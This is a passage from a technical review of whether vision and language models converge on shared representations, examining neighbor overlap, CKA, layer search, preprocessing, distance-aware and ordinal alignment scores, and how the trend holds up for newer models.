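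No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recomputed the trend on WIT-1024 with every embedding reduced to the same dimension, or to have compared neighbor overlap with the models' intrinsic dimension. The effect of dimension on the reported trend is therefore unmeasured. An easy first test would be to reduce every model's embeddings to 100 dimensions and plot the scores again. Embeddings with 100 coordinates can still differ in intrinsic dimension, so researchers would need to estimate that separately.

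## Choosing layers, pooling and preprocessing

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider embeddings. Anyone comparing a 12-layer image model with a 32-layer language model has 384 pairs of layers to choose from, and must first turn each picture and caption into a single vector. The 2024 protocol specified how to do both, and later studies mostly copied it.

### From a caption to one vector

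At each layer, a language model has a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). A vision transformer has one for every patch of the image, plus one for the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. Huh and colleagues reduced these vectors to a score as follows.

1. For the image, take the class token at each layer.
2. For the caption, average the vectors of all its tokens at each layer.
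3. Cut extreme entries off at the 95th percentile.
4. Scale every vector to length 1.
5. Compute neighbor overlap for all pairs of layers and keep the highest value. (The candidates also included some concatenated features.)

The last step follows Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares neural networks with brain recordings. Huh and colleagues included this step because they did not know in advance which layers would match.

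Huh and colleagues found no strong alignment when they used the last token instead of the average over tokens, even though only the last token can draw on the whole caption in a model that processes text from left to right. A plausible reason is that the last token's vector mostly serves to predict the next word, and whatever follows a Wikipedia caption may have little to do with the picture. When they added a prompt ending in "This is an image of a", the last token gave similar trends to averaging, with slightly lower scores.

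The order of steps 3 and 4 can matter too. Koepke and colleagues describe scaling before cutting in their main text and the reverse in their appendix. Cutting last leaves vectors of somewhat unequal length. This matters if one then finds neighbors by inner product, because a long vector can have a large inner product with almost every other vector. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compared two sets of embeddings in which 98% of the points were identical and the rest were outliers. Neighborhood scores still behaved badly, because with inner products a single outlier can disrupt neighborhoods throughout the sample. Scaling to unit length as the last step prevents this.

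### A few very large coordinates

Step 3 is there because some coordinates in transformers take values far larger than all the others. The size of these values varies by model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In models whose middle layers contain very large values, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

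A large value in the first token can change an item's neighbors even after averaging, as in this invented example. Suppose the first token of every caption has the value 1,200 in one coordinate, whatever the caption says, and the other tokens have nearly zero there. Averaging divides the 1,200 by the number of tokens. The other 1,000 coordinates have a typical size of 1 after averaging. Using only those coordinates, the dog's caption has a cosine of 0.2 with the wolf's and 0 with the truck's.

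| Caption | Tokens | Large coordinate | Cosine with dog | Cosine after cutting the large coordinate to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 12 | 100 | – | – |
| wolf | 15 | 80 | 0.909 | 0.203 |
| truck | 10 | 120 | 0.922 | 0.004 |

Without the cut, the truck is closer to the dog than the wolf is, only because the truck's caption is shorter. Short captions would be close to everything and become hubs.

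Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that averaging over all tokens gave essentially any two words, even random ones, a cosine similarity of nearly 1, because one early token dominated the average. Leaving out the first token solved the problem. In speech models, *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found that in every layer after the input, one coordinate had a mean several orders of magnitude above the next highest. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) describes tokens in vision encoders that have high cosine similarity across unrelated images because their large entries fall in the same coordinates. Averaging over all patches would mix such tokens into the image's embedding, which is one argument for using the class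 token.

Cárdenas Piepereit also compared two trained models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, with untrained copies of the same architectures. In the middle layers, neighbor overlap was higher for the trained pair (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained pair (0.05 to 0.06), but CKA was lower (about 0.01, against 0.8). Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to the large coordinates, which probably do explain the trained pair's low value. Width alone would produce the untrained pair's high value, because two unrelated models with widths of about 800 would have a CKA of about 0.94 on a sample of this size (24 word pairs, or 48 items).

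Centering, or subtracting the average embedding, also changes the score. Huh and colleagues don't list it among their steps for neighbor overlap, but Bangachev and colleagues found that centering and normalization consistently improve alignment between models. Scores from papers with different preprocessing are therefore hard to compare, and a step that raises scores more for models with large outliers could also change the trend across models.

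### The best of many comparisons

If two models are unrelated, each pair of layers scores close to the chance level, some slightly above it and some slightly below. The pair with the maximum score is then highest only by chance, and that score tends to rise as one searches more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues put a limit on this effect. Suppose that the chance scores have mean μ and that their upper tail falls off at least as fast as that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M pairs of layers,

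$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}]\le\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where C is a constant that can be set to 3. The proof starts from the fact that the probability of at least one score exceeding some level is at most M times the probability for a single score. A normal tail shrinks so fast that the level only has to rise in proportion to √log M to cancel the factor of M. The argument doesn't require the pairs to be independent, which is important because neighboring layers are usually very similar.

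The maximum over layer pairs is still inflated when each pair is calibrated separately, because each unrelated pair has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold, and among 384 pairs some probably will. Gröger and colleagues instead calibrate the maximum. They shuffle the captions, apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model, recompute all the layer pairs and keep the highest score. Repeating this 200 times or more shows how high the maximum gets by chance, and the rest of the procedure is the same as for a single pair. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighboring layers, whereas separate shuffles would treat the layers as independent and overcorrect. For neighbor overlap, 200 shuffles take about 52 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card, or 20 seconds for 384 pairs.

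One test compared pairs of synthetic models, each with 2 to 128 layers of independent random numbers. The highest uncorrected CKA across layer pairs rose with the number of layers, even though the models were unrelated. Calibrating the maximum itself kept it flat, while calibrating each layer pair separately still left some inflation.

The simulation shows that the effect exists, but it may be very small. The simulated embeddings had eight times as many dimensions as samples. With 1,024 samples, width alone would give a CKA of about 0.89, with a standard deviation of only 0.00015 by a rough calculation. Going from 4 layer pairs to 16,384 would then add less than 0.001 to the CKA.

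### How much the search adds to neighbor overlap

The chance standard deviation of about 0.001 for neighbor overlap, which treats the items as independent, comes from this formula:

$$\sigma=\frac{n-1-k}{(n-1)\sqrt{n(n-2)}}$$

At n = 1,024 and k = 10 it gives 0.00097. The expected maximum of M normally distributed scores is at most σ√(2 ln M) above their mean, which gives these upper limits:

| Layer pairs searched | Added by the search | Best score expected by chance |
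|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 384 | 0.0033 | 0.013 |
| 3,840 | 0.0039 | 0.014 |

The search could therefore account for only a few percent of the 0.135 that DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B scored on WIT-1024. It could contribute even less to the trend, because it affects the trend only by adding more to the scores of deep models than to those of shallow ones, and searching ten times as many pairs adds only about 0.0006.

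The items are not independent, which could make the effect larger. If every neighbor relation were mutual, σ would rise to about 0.0014. Strong hubs could raise it to 0.0016, and the search over 3,840 pairs would then add as much as 0.0065. Similarity between neighboring layers makes the effect smaller, because it reduces the number of separate attempts.

The calibrated results are consistent with an effect of this size. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated the maximum, the trend in neighbor overlap barely changed. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, the correlation between neighbor overlap on DOCCI and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66 both before and after calibration.

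### What shuffling leaves in

Shuffling measures the effect of luck when models are unrelated, but luck also affects a search over the layers of related models. If each of an item's ten neighbors had an independent probability of 0.135 of being shared, the score on 1,024 items would have a standard deviation of about 0.0034, more than three times the standard deviation for unrelated models. The search favors layer pairs that happen to do well on these items, so the highest score tends to overstate how well the same layers would do on new ones. Much of this noise is probably common to all the layers, because they process the same items, and common noise doesn't affect which pair scores highest. The size of the remaining bias is hard to predict.

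A second problem is that a deeper model has more layers that really differ from one another, so its best match can be better even if its typical layer is no closer to the other model. Suppose that the overlap with an image model peaks at 0.14 when a language model is 80% of the way through its layers, and falls by 0.015 for every 10% of depth on either side. A model with 8 layers has none at exactly 80%, and its best layer, at 75%, scores 0.1325. A model with 40 layers has one at 80%, which scores 0.14. Averaged over all layers, the deeper model scores slightly lower (0.090 against 0.094). Calibration won't remove the difference between the two maxima, because both reflect real overlap rather than chance.

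For the models in the 2024 experiment, finer layer spacing alone can't explain much of the difference in scores. The language models have between 24 and 80 layers. Even with 24, some layer is always within about 2% of the model's depth from the peak, which lowers the score by at most 0.003 in this example. But a deeper model might also have a kind of layer that the shallower one lacks. Its higher score would then come from that one layer, and it would be misleading to describe the result as "larger models converge".

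### Which layers match

The best matches between images and text mostly occur late in both models, but before the last layer. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* compares every pair of layers on WIT-1024. The overlap between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B peaks at 0.143, at layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, about 85% of the way through each. Final layers never gave the highest score in the paper's heatmaps, and overlap at the final layer was generally a poorer guide to a language model's performance. *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) lists layer 25 of Llama3-8B and layer 36 of a giant vision transformer as the best match, about 78% and 90% of the way through. RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, is an exception because its best layer was its last.

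Other measures give similar results. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found the highest cycle-kNN scores in the intermediate to late layers of both models, and this also held for models of 3D shapes. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) tested how well the embeddings of vision and language models predict each other, and found low values in the earliest layers and higher ones in later layers. However, even early language layers could predict late vision layers, while early vision layers predicted no language layer well.

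These results suggest comparing all models at the same relative depth, say 80%, to test whether the trend with scale arises because larger models have more layers to choose from. Wolfram and Schein found that layers at corresponding depths of different language models resemble each other most, so the comparison makes sense among language models. A single depth would be unfair to a model like RoBERTa, so one should repeat the comparison at several depths. Another option is to search the same number of evenly spaced layers in every model, perhaps 12. If the trend is as steep under these rules as it is for the maximum over layers, the larger choice of layers is not producing it. If the trend flattens, the increase with scale may be limited to each model's best layer.

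To keep the layer search from inflating the score by chance, one can choose the layers with 512 of the queries and score them with the other 512. It is best to keep all 1,024 items in the gallery for both steps, because halving the gallery would double the neighborhood fraction at k = 10.

In their ImageNet experiments, Koepke and colleagues similarly searched for the best layers for RSA with 5 images per class and computed the reported score with 15 per class. In their gallery experiments, they normally chose the layers on WIT-1024 and reused them for every larger gallery. This raises the opposite worry, that the overlap fell only because the best layers for a thousand items are not the best for a million. They therefore repeated the search at six gallery sizes from 1,024 to a million. In one version they chose layers separately for k = 1, k = 10 and k = n/100, and in another they chose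 them at k = 10 and used them for all three. They also subtracted the score expected from shuffled pairings, to correct for the search. The overlap at small fixed k still fell in both versions. Choosing layers separately for each k is the stricter test, because the original layers remain among the candidates and a new search cannot lower the uncorrected score.

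## Agreeing on who the neighbors are and on how far away they are

Whichever layers one compares, two models can have identical neighbor lists for every item and still disagree about distances, as in this invented example:

| Item | Angle in image model | Angle in language model | Neighbors in both models, nearest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0° | 0° | wolf, cart, truck |
| wolf | 10° | 30° | dog, cart, truck |
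| cart | 80° | 160° | truck, wolf, dog |
| truck | 100° | 165° | cart, wolf, dog |

The overlap is 1 at every k. But in the image model the cart and the truck are twice as far apart as the dog and the wolf (20° against 10°), while in the language model they are a sixth as far apart (5° against 30°). Multiplying all the distances in one model by the same number would not remove this difference.

Two groups have tested whether real models agree on distances as well as neighbors, as the ideal learners in the 2024 mathematics do.

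### A kernel that fades with distance

Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that replaces the inner product of two embeddings with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(a,b)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as the distance between embeddings grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With a small bandwidth, only close pairs have a similarity much above zero, so the score should depend on exact distances within neighborhoods.

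They computed this score for the 204 cross-modal pairs at four bandwidths. At σ = 0.1, raw CKA was near 1, but the shuffled scores were about as high, so calibrated CKA was near zero and most pairs were not significant. At σ = 0.5, the calibrated scores were significant and rose with language-model scale at first, then leveled off and dipped slightly for the largest models. At σ = 2 and σ = 5, the scores were also significant but stayed flat as scale increased.

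Neighbor overlap, by contrast, remained significant at every k that Gröger and colleagues tried. They concluded that models agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. Their Aristotelian hypothesis should therefore mean convergence to "shared topological structure rather than shared metric structure". The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, which they present as a refinement rather than a refutation.

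The result at σ = 0.1 is weak evidence about distances, however, because the kernel is almost zero even for near neighbors. If embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The nearest neighbor in DINOv2-base has an average cosine of about 0.8 on WIT-1024, which gives these kernel values:

| Bandwidth σ | Item with itself | Pair with cosine 0.8 | Pair with cosine 0 |
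|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.000000002 | 0 (to 40 decimal places) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

At σ = 0.1, each item is similar to itself and to practically nothing else, so any two models have nearly the same table of similarities, and shuffling the captions barely changes it. The little variation that remains comes from the closest pairs in the gallery, since a pair with cosine 0.9 has 22,000 times the similarity of a pair with cosine 0.8. The score therefore barely reflects the distances to ordinary neighbors.

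At σ = 5, the kernel is nearly linear in cosine, so the score is close to linear CKA. Only σ = 0.5 gives near neighbors much more weight than distant pairs without reducing them to almost nothing. The models showed significant agreement at that setting, but the result is ambiguous because two models that agreed only on which pairs are close would also score above chance. Testing agreement on distances separately requires holding the neighbors fixed.

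### Separating scale from distance

You and colleagues designed such a test. It follows from their objection that neighbor overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once, in scale and in whether degrees of similarity count. Four scores separate the two:

| | Which items are linked | Which items are linked, and how far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbor overlap | Neighbor overlap weighted by distance agreement |
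| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap weighted by distance agreement |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the items in a gallery with the smallest possible total length of links. To build one, go through all pairs from closest to farthest and link a pair only if earlier links do not already connect it, directly or through other items. The result has n − 1 links. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of links in the two models, the global score is the share they have in common:

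$$\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{n-1}$$

In the earlier example with six animals and vehicles, the image model's tree is the chain dog–wolf–cat–horse–cart–truck and the language model's is wolf–cat–dog–horse–cart–truck. They share three of five links (wolf–cat, horse–cart and cart–truck), so the score is 0.6. Shuffling the items at random gives an average score of 2/n, which is 0.33 for six items and 0.002 for 1,024.

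You et al. computed both identity scores, neighbor overlap and tree overlap, for the 204 model pairs on WIT-1024, calibrating the best score over all layer pairs. Both scores were significant for every model pair. Within model families, both generally rose with model size, and they ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods to the structure that connects the whole sample.

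### How global is the tree?

A rank correlation of 0.968 could also mean that the two scores measure nearly the same thing. If no two distances are equal, the tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. When the procedure reaches an item's shortest link, that item has no links yet, so the pair can't already be connected and the procedure must accept the link. At most two items can share such a link, which happens when each is the other's nearest neighbor. At least 512 of the 1,023 links in a tree over 1,024 items are therefore nearest-neighbor links.

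Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the tree links that two models shared on the image-text pairs they studied. The remaining shared links were more numerous than chance would produce, but showed no established trend with model size.

In an appendix, You et al. defend the word "global" with an example of two groups of k + 1 points on a line, separated by a wide gap. Each point's k nearest neighbors are all in its own group, but the tree must cross the gap because it connects every point. They add that "global" refers to this connectedness, and that individual links need not be long.

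As the appendix says, the tree contains information missing from the neighbor lists. Shi and colleagues prove that in general neither the tree nor the neighbor sets determine the other. But the score counts all links equally, and in the two-group example only one link crosses the gap. With k = 10, the tree has 21 links, so two models could connect the groups differently and still score 0.95.

The imbalance is just as large in a bigger constructed case, a gallery of 64 tight, well-separated categories with 16 items each. The tree has 960 links inside categories and 63 between them. Two models score about 0.94 if they arrange the items identically inside each category but place the categories in unrelated ways. They score only about 0.12 if they place the categories identically but arrange the items inside at random. Almost all of that 0.12 comes from chance matches inside the categories, because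 a link between two categories counts as shared only if both models connect them through the same two items.

Tree overlap therefore mostly measures local agreement. You et al. are right that the earlier comparison mixed scale with distance, but their results do not establish that global relations converge. A fairer test of that would count only the tree links that do not join nearest neighbors.

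Shi and colleagues also question whether calibrated CKA lacks a trend. They argue that calibrating the maximum over layers can remove a trend, because the maximum expected by chance grows with the effective dimension of the embeddings. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, at mid depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge globally.

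### Requiring the distances to agree

For the distance-aware scores, You and colleagues keep the same shared neighbors or tree links but give each a weight between 0 and 1. They first divide all distances in a model by that model's 90th-percentile distance, so that overall scale does not matter. If a shared pair then has distances $d_A$ and $d_B$ in the two models, its weight is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

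The tolerance τ sets how closely the two distances must agree. Equivalently, the weight is the smaller distance divided by the larger, raised to the power 1/τ. If one distance is 10% larger than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01.

The table shows the average calibrated score as a percentage of the corresponding score without weights.

| Tolerance τ | Neighbor overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
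|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The pattern was similar with cosine similarities instead of distances, and for 143 pairs of video and language models. The scores fell somewhat faster with distances adapted to how the embeddings vary around each item.

The drop to 5.8% adds little information beyond the other two numbers. Suppose the mismatches in log distance follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, so that small mismatches are common and large ones rare. The average weight is then τ/(τ + μ). A mean of 0.17 fits the 85.6% at τ = 1 and predicts 37% at τ = 0.1 and 5.6% at τ = 0.01, close to the measured values. The model is rough, because the best layers can change with τ, but it suggests that distances to shared neighbors typically differ by roughly 10% to 20%, and that the score falls steeply because the tolerance τ becomes much smaller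 than that. Any two models with mismatches of this size would show the same drop.

It is also hard to say whether such a mismatch is large. In high dimension, many distances are similar, so two models might agree to within 15% just because all near neighbors are about equally far away. The calibration does not test this, because shuffling the captions removes most of the shared neighbors along with their distances. A more direct control would keep the shared pairs and shuffle only the distances among them.

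You and colleagues recognize that stricter requirements must lower the scores, so they rely mainly on the trend with model size. They computed the rank correlation between size and score within each model family, which has only three to five members, and averaged the results. For neighbor overlap, the averages were:

| | No distance requirement | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
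| Language-model size | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Vision-model size | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Permutation tests confirmed that the trend weakens between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001 for both kinds of model, in both neighbor and tree overlap.

Scores at the strictest settings are weak evidence. An overlap of 0.135 on WIT-1024 is about 1,380 shared list entries. At the average rate of loss, their combined weight at τ = 0.0001 would be about 1, so the score would depend on one or two pairs whose distances happen to match almost exactly. It would be too noisy to show a trend even if larger models did agree better on distances.

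At τ = 0.1 the combined weight would be about 540, and noise is a much smaller problem. The trend with language-model size is much weaker there, while the trend with vision-model size has hardly changed. This supports the claim that distances converge less than neighbors do as language models grow, but gives much less support for the same claim about vision models.

Because neighbor overlap itself rises with language-model size, the distances to shared neighbors probably agree less well in larger language models. But the models may still agree about which neighbors are closer. If near neighbors lie at 0.7 of the reference distance in an image model and at 0.6 in a language model, every shared pair has a ratio of 0.86 and a weight of only 0.21 at τ = 0.1, even if both models put the neighbors in the same order. You and colleagues tried other reference distances, from the 50th to the 95th percentile,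 and got nearly the same results. But these are all distances between typical pairs, so they would not correct for a shift that affects only near neighbors. Dividing by the typical distance to a near neighbor would correct for such a shift.

### Comparing the order of distances

Agreement on which of two items is closer falls between agreement on neighbors' identities and agreement on their distances. Soares, Gawade and colleagues define two scores for it in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. The triplet score is the probability that two models agree on whether a random item is closer to a second item or to a third. The quadruplet score is the probability that they agree on which of two separate pairs, such as dog–wolf and cart–truck, is closer together. Both scores have a chance level of one half, whatever the sample size or width, as long as ties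 are rare.

In the four-item example at the start of this section, the triplet score is 1 because, for each item, both models put the other three in the same order of distance. The quadruplet score is only 1/3 because the models agree on just one of the three comparisons, that dog–truck is farther apart than wolf–cart. They disagree on whether dog–wolf is closer than cart–truck and on whether dog–cart is closer than wolf–truck.

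These scores are stricter than neighbor overlap at a single k. Soares and colleagues prove that, without ties, the triplet score is 1 exactly when neighbor overlap is 1 at every k. A perfect quadruplet score requires more because it compares distances measured from different items. Over all pairs of distances, the two scores combine into a version of Kendall's rank correlation, in which the quadruplet score has more than 99% of the weight at n = 1,024. RSA therefore resembles the quadruplet score, although it uses a different rank correlation. Shi and colleagues place both kinds of ranking between neighbor sets and exact distances in their ordering of tests.

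The triplet score cannot replace neighbor overlap, because it mostly compares items that are not close neighbors. For any item in WIT-1024, only about 2% of triplets include one of its ten nearest neighbors. Two models could therefore have a high triplet score and still disagree about most of an item's nearest neighbors. Computing the triplet score only among the neighbors that two models share would show whether the mismatch that You and colleagues found reflects different orderings or only a shift in distances.

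An ordinal score would also be a better global counterpart to neighbor overlap than the spanning tree, because it covers all distances without depending on their exact sizes. Gröger and colleagues do not include RSA in their comparison of trends before and after calibration. Soares and colleagues compared CLIP's representations of ImageNet pictures and their text labels across three model sizes. The triplet and quadruplet scores rose with model size, while CKA fell for the largest model. But CLIP is trained to match pictures with text, so these results are not evidence that separately trained models converge.

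With enough items, the order of the distances alone can determine the distances. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) derives conditions under which triplet or quadruplet comparisons fix the positions of points in a large sample, except for shifts, rotations, reflections and overall scale. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) studies the same question for points on a sphere, where embeddings of length 1 lie. However, the points must not fall into isolated clusters. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) gives an example with two clusters on a line, in which very different arrangements agree on every triplet. It suggests that this could happen if people rated the similarity of words in a set where half were colors and half were animals.

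Even neighbor lists can be enough to determine distances. *Metric recovery from directed unweighted graphs* (2014) shows how to estimate the density of points and the local scale of distances from a graph that records only which points are near each other. In a large enough sample, these estimates recover the distances between all points. Under the assumptions of that result, two models that agreed on all neighbors in an unlimited gallery would also have to agree on distances. Models can therefore share neighbors without sharing distances when the gallery is small or the agreement is only partial, and both conditions hold in the experiments on WIT-1024.

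## Which measure of model scale the trend is plotted against

You et al. correlated their scores with model size, but most of the evidence for convergence comes from plots with model performance on the horizontal axis. Huh et al. claim in their 2024 abstract that models measure distances more alike "as vision models and language models get larger". Yet their main cross-modal plot uses 1 minus bits per byte as its horizontal axis and has no axis for size. Bits per byte is the average number of bits a language model needs to encode each byte of a text. In follow-up tests, they measured language models' performance on HellaSwag (common sense) and GSM8K (grade-school math), and vision models' performance by the number of VTAB tasks solved.

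The choice of scale measure matters because the arguments for expecting convergence involve different kinds of scale. The argument from model size concerns the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the argument from many tasks concerns the amount and variety of training data. A small model with a lot of good training data can outperform a larger one, so ranking models by parameter count can give a different order from ranking them by training data.

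Gröger and colleagues plotted their scores against the language models' performance rank, and then against bits per byte. Ranks space the models evenly no matter how close their performance is, which can make a curve look straighter or more bent than it is. On both axes, neighbor overlap still rose after calibration, while CKA did not. But both axes put the same twelve models in the same order, so the agreement between them doesn't show whether size or performance matters.

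### Extending the line to newer models

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend continues, using 55 language models on WIT-1024. Nineteen are from the 2024 paper and 36 are newer, including models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line to the original 19 models, predicting overlap with DINOv2 from the benchmark score. They then used the line to predict the overlap of the newer models and measured its accuracy by

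$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is a newer model's overlap, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar a$ is the average overlap of the newer models. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average for every model gives 0. Because the line was fitted to other models, it can do worse than the average, which gives a negative value.

The table shows averages over four sizes of DINOv2. The last two columns come from a follow-up with 25 recent base models, trained only to predict text, and 20 recent post-trained models, trained further, for instance to follow instructions.

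| Benchmark | Original 19 | Newer 36 | Recent base models | Recent post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| Wikitext (text prediction) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |

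For the 36 newer models, the line has some predictive value on HellaSwag and Wikitext but fails on the other four benchmarks. It also fails for base models alone, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues write that the gap between base and post-trained models has no consistent sign, but in their table the post-trained models have the lower R² on all six benchmarks, so post-training may contribute to the failure.

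The positive R² values on HellaSwag and Wikitext are less reassuring than they look, because both turn negative when base and post-trained models are separated. Part of the reason may be that the pooled set has 45 models rather than 36. Pooling can also raise R² by itself. If the groups differ in average overlap, the pooled set has more variation, and a line that captures only the difference between the groups can predict overlap better than the overall average does.

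A negative R² does not show that overlap has stopped rising. In this invented example, the old line makes predictions for three newer models:

| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overlap | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | |
| Actual overlap, case A | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | −5 |
| Actual overlap, case B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 | −5 |

In case A, overlap rises at the predicted rate but from a lower starting point, while in case B it stops rising. The plots are better evidence for case B, because on the four benchmarks where the line fails, newer models that outperform Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original models, do not have higher overlap with DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues don't report a slope for the newer models alone, which would show how flat the plateau is.

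Repeating the test with calibrated RSA and CKA gave a negative R² for the newer models on all six benchmarks. Smoothed curves through all 55 models also flattened over the range of the newer ones. For CKA, R² was at most 0.32 even among the original models, so there was little trend to continue.

Among the original 19 models, calibrated RSA had an R² of 0.69 on Wikitext, close to the 0.73 for neighbor overlap. Because RSA uses all pairs of items, this is evidence that agreement beyond near neighbors also rises with language-model quality.

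### Why the line might fail

Overlap may have a ceiling that better language models can't raise. Huh and colleagues expected it to be limited both by the information that pictures and captions share and by the capacity of each model. In the 55-model test, the vision models and the captions stay fixed while the language models improve. The plateau appears with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes it less likely that the vision model is too small. But the four belong to one family, and another kind of vision model might allow higher overlap, as CLIP did in 2024. The terse captions of WIT-1024 could also limit overlap for every pair of models.

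Benchmark saturation does not explain the plateau well. Scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, so a further increase in overlap would look steeper. Saturation may explain why the line still seems to fit on HellaSwag. If the newer models score in much the same range as the best original ones, predicting their overlap requires little extrapolation.

Reasoning skill may also have little to do with how a model arranges captions. Extra training on math problems could double a model's GSM8K score without changing which captions it places near "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog". The relationship between overlap and GSM8K was already nonlinear in 2024, when Huh and colleagues described it as "emergence"-like. In such a curve, math scores stay low until overlap is fairly high and then climb quickly. With the axes swapped, as in the 2026 regression, overlap climbs quickly and then levels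 off as math scores rise. A straight line would therefore predict too much overlap for strong models even if nothing had changed since 2024.

If overlap with DINOv2 has a ceiling, the trend should flatten on every benchmark, but if reasoning skill is irrelevant to overlap, it should flatten only on reasoning benchmarks. The results for all 36 newer models fit the reasoning explanation better, while those for base models fit the ceiling better. One could test the reasoning explanation by comparing newer models that predict text equally well but differ widely on GSM8K. If their overlap with DINOv2 is the same, math skill is the wrong measure to plot the trend against.

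Finally, convergence may really have stopped. The 55-model test can't distinguish this from a ceiling, because both would produce the same plateau. Koepke and colleagues list no model sizes above 70 billion parameters, while frontier language models have more than a trillion, according to Bangachev and colleagues. The test does show that a better reasoning score no longer predicts higher overlap with DINOv2 on these captions.

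### Video and audio

Results from video suggest that comparing language models with a weak video model can hide a trend. Gröger and colleagues compared their three language-model families with four sizes of the video model VideoMAE on 1,024 captioned clips. Neighbor overlap rose clearly with language-model quality only for the two largest, VideoMAE-Large and VideoMAE-Huge. With the two smaller ones, overlap stayed limited regardless of the language model's size. Calibrated CKA showed no trend at any VideoMAE size.

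These four video models also had extra training on Kinetics, a collection of clips labeled with human actions. This training raised their overlap above that of the original VideoMAE models. Action labels are a form of language, so part of the agreement may come from people's verbal categories, as with CLIP.

Koepke and colleagues found a slight slope for video, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Gröger and colleagues. Koepke and colleagues tested only one video model, and the strength of the video model seems to matter. They also tested only one audio model, so their flat result for audio is too little evidence to conclude that there is no trend.

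### How many observations are 204 pairs?

The 204 cross-modal pairs on WIT-1024 come from pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, so each language model appears in 17 pairs. If one language model handles Wikipedia captions unusually well, all 17 of its scores go up.

Suppose that each score is the sum of a language-model effect, a vision-model effect and an effect specific to the pair, all with variance 1. The variance of the average score is then

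$$\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{17}+\frac{1}{204}\approx 0.147$$

If the 204 scores were independent and had the same total variance, the variance would be 3/204, or about 0.015. Treating the pairs as independent therefore understates the variance by a factor of ten.

The relevant sample size for a trend with language-model skill is twelve. With twelve observations, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.96, whereas 204 independent observations would have given an interval from 0.81 to 0.88. The trend is still clearly positive, but its strength is much less certain.

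The twelve language models belong to only three families (five BLOOM, three OpenLLaMA and four LLaMA models), so even twelve overstates the number of independent data points. Models in a family share a design and most of their training data. The BLOOM models, for instance, were trained on many languages, while the captions are in English, so a difference in overlap between BLOOM and LLaMA could reflect the training languages rather than scale. The trends that You and colleagues found within families are therefore more convincing, though a family of three models would fall into perfect order by chance one time in six.

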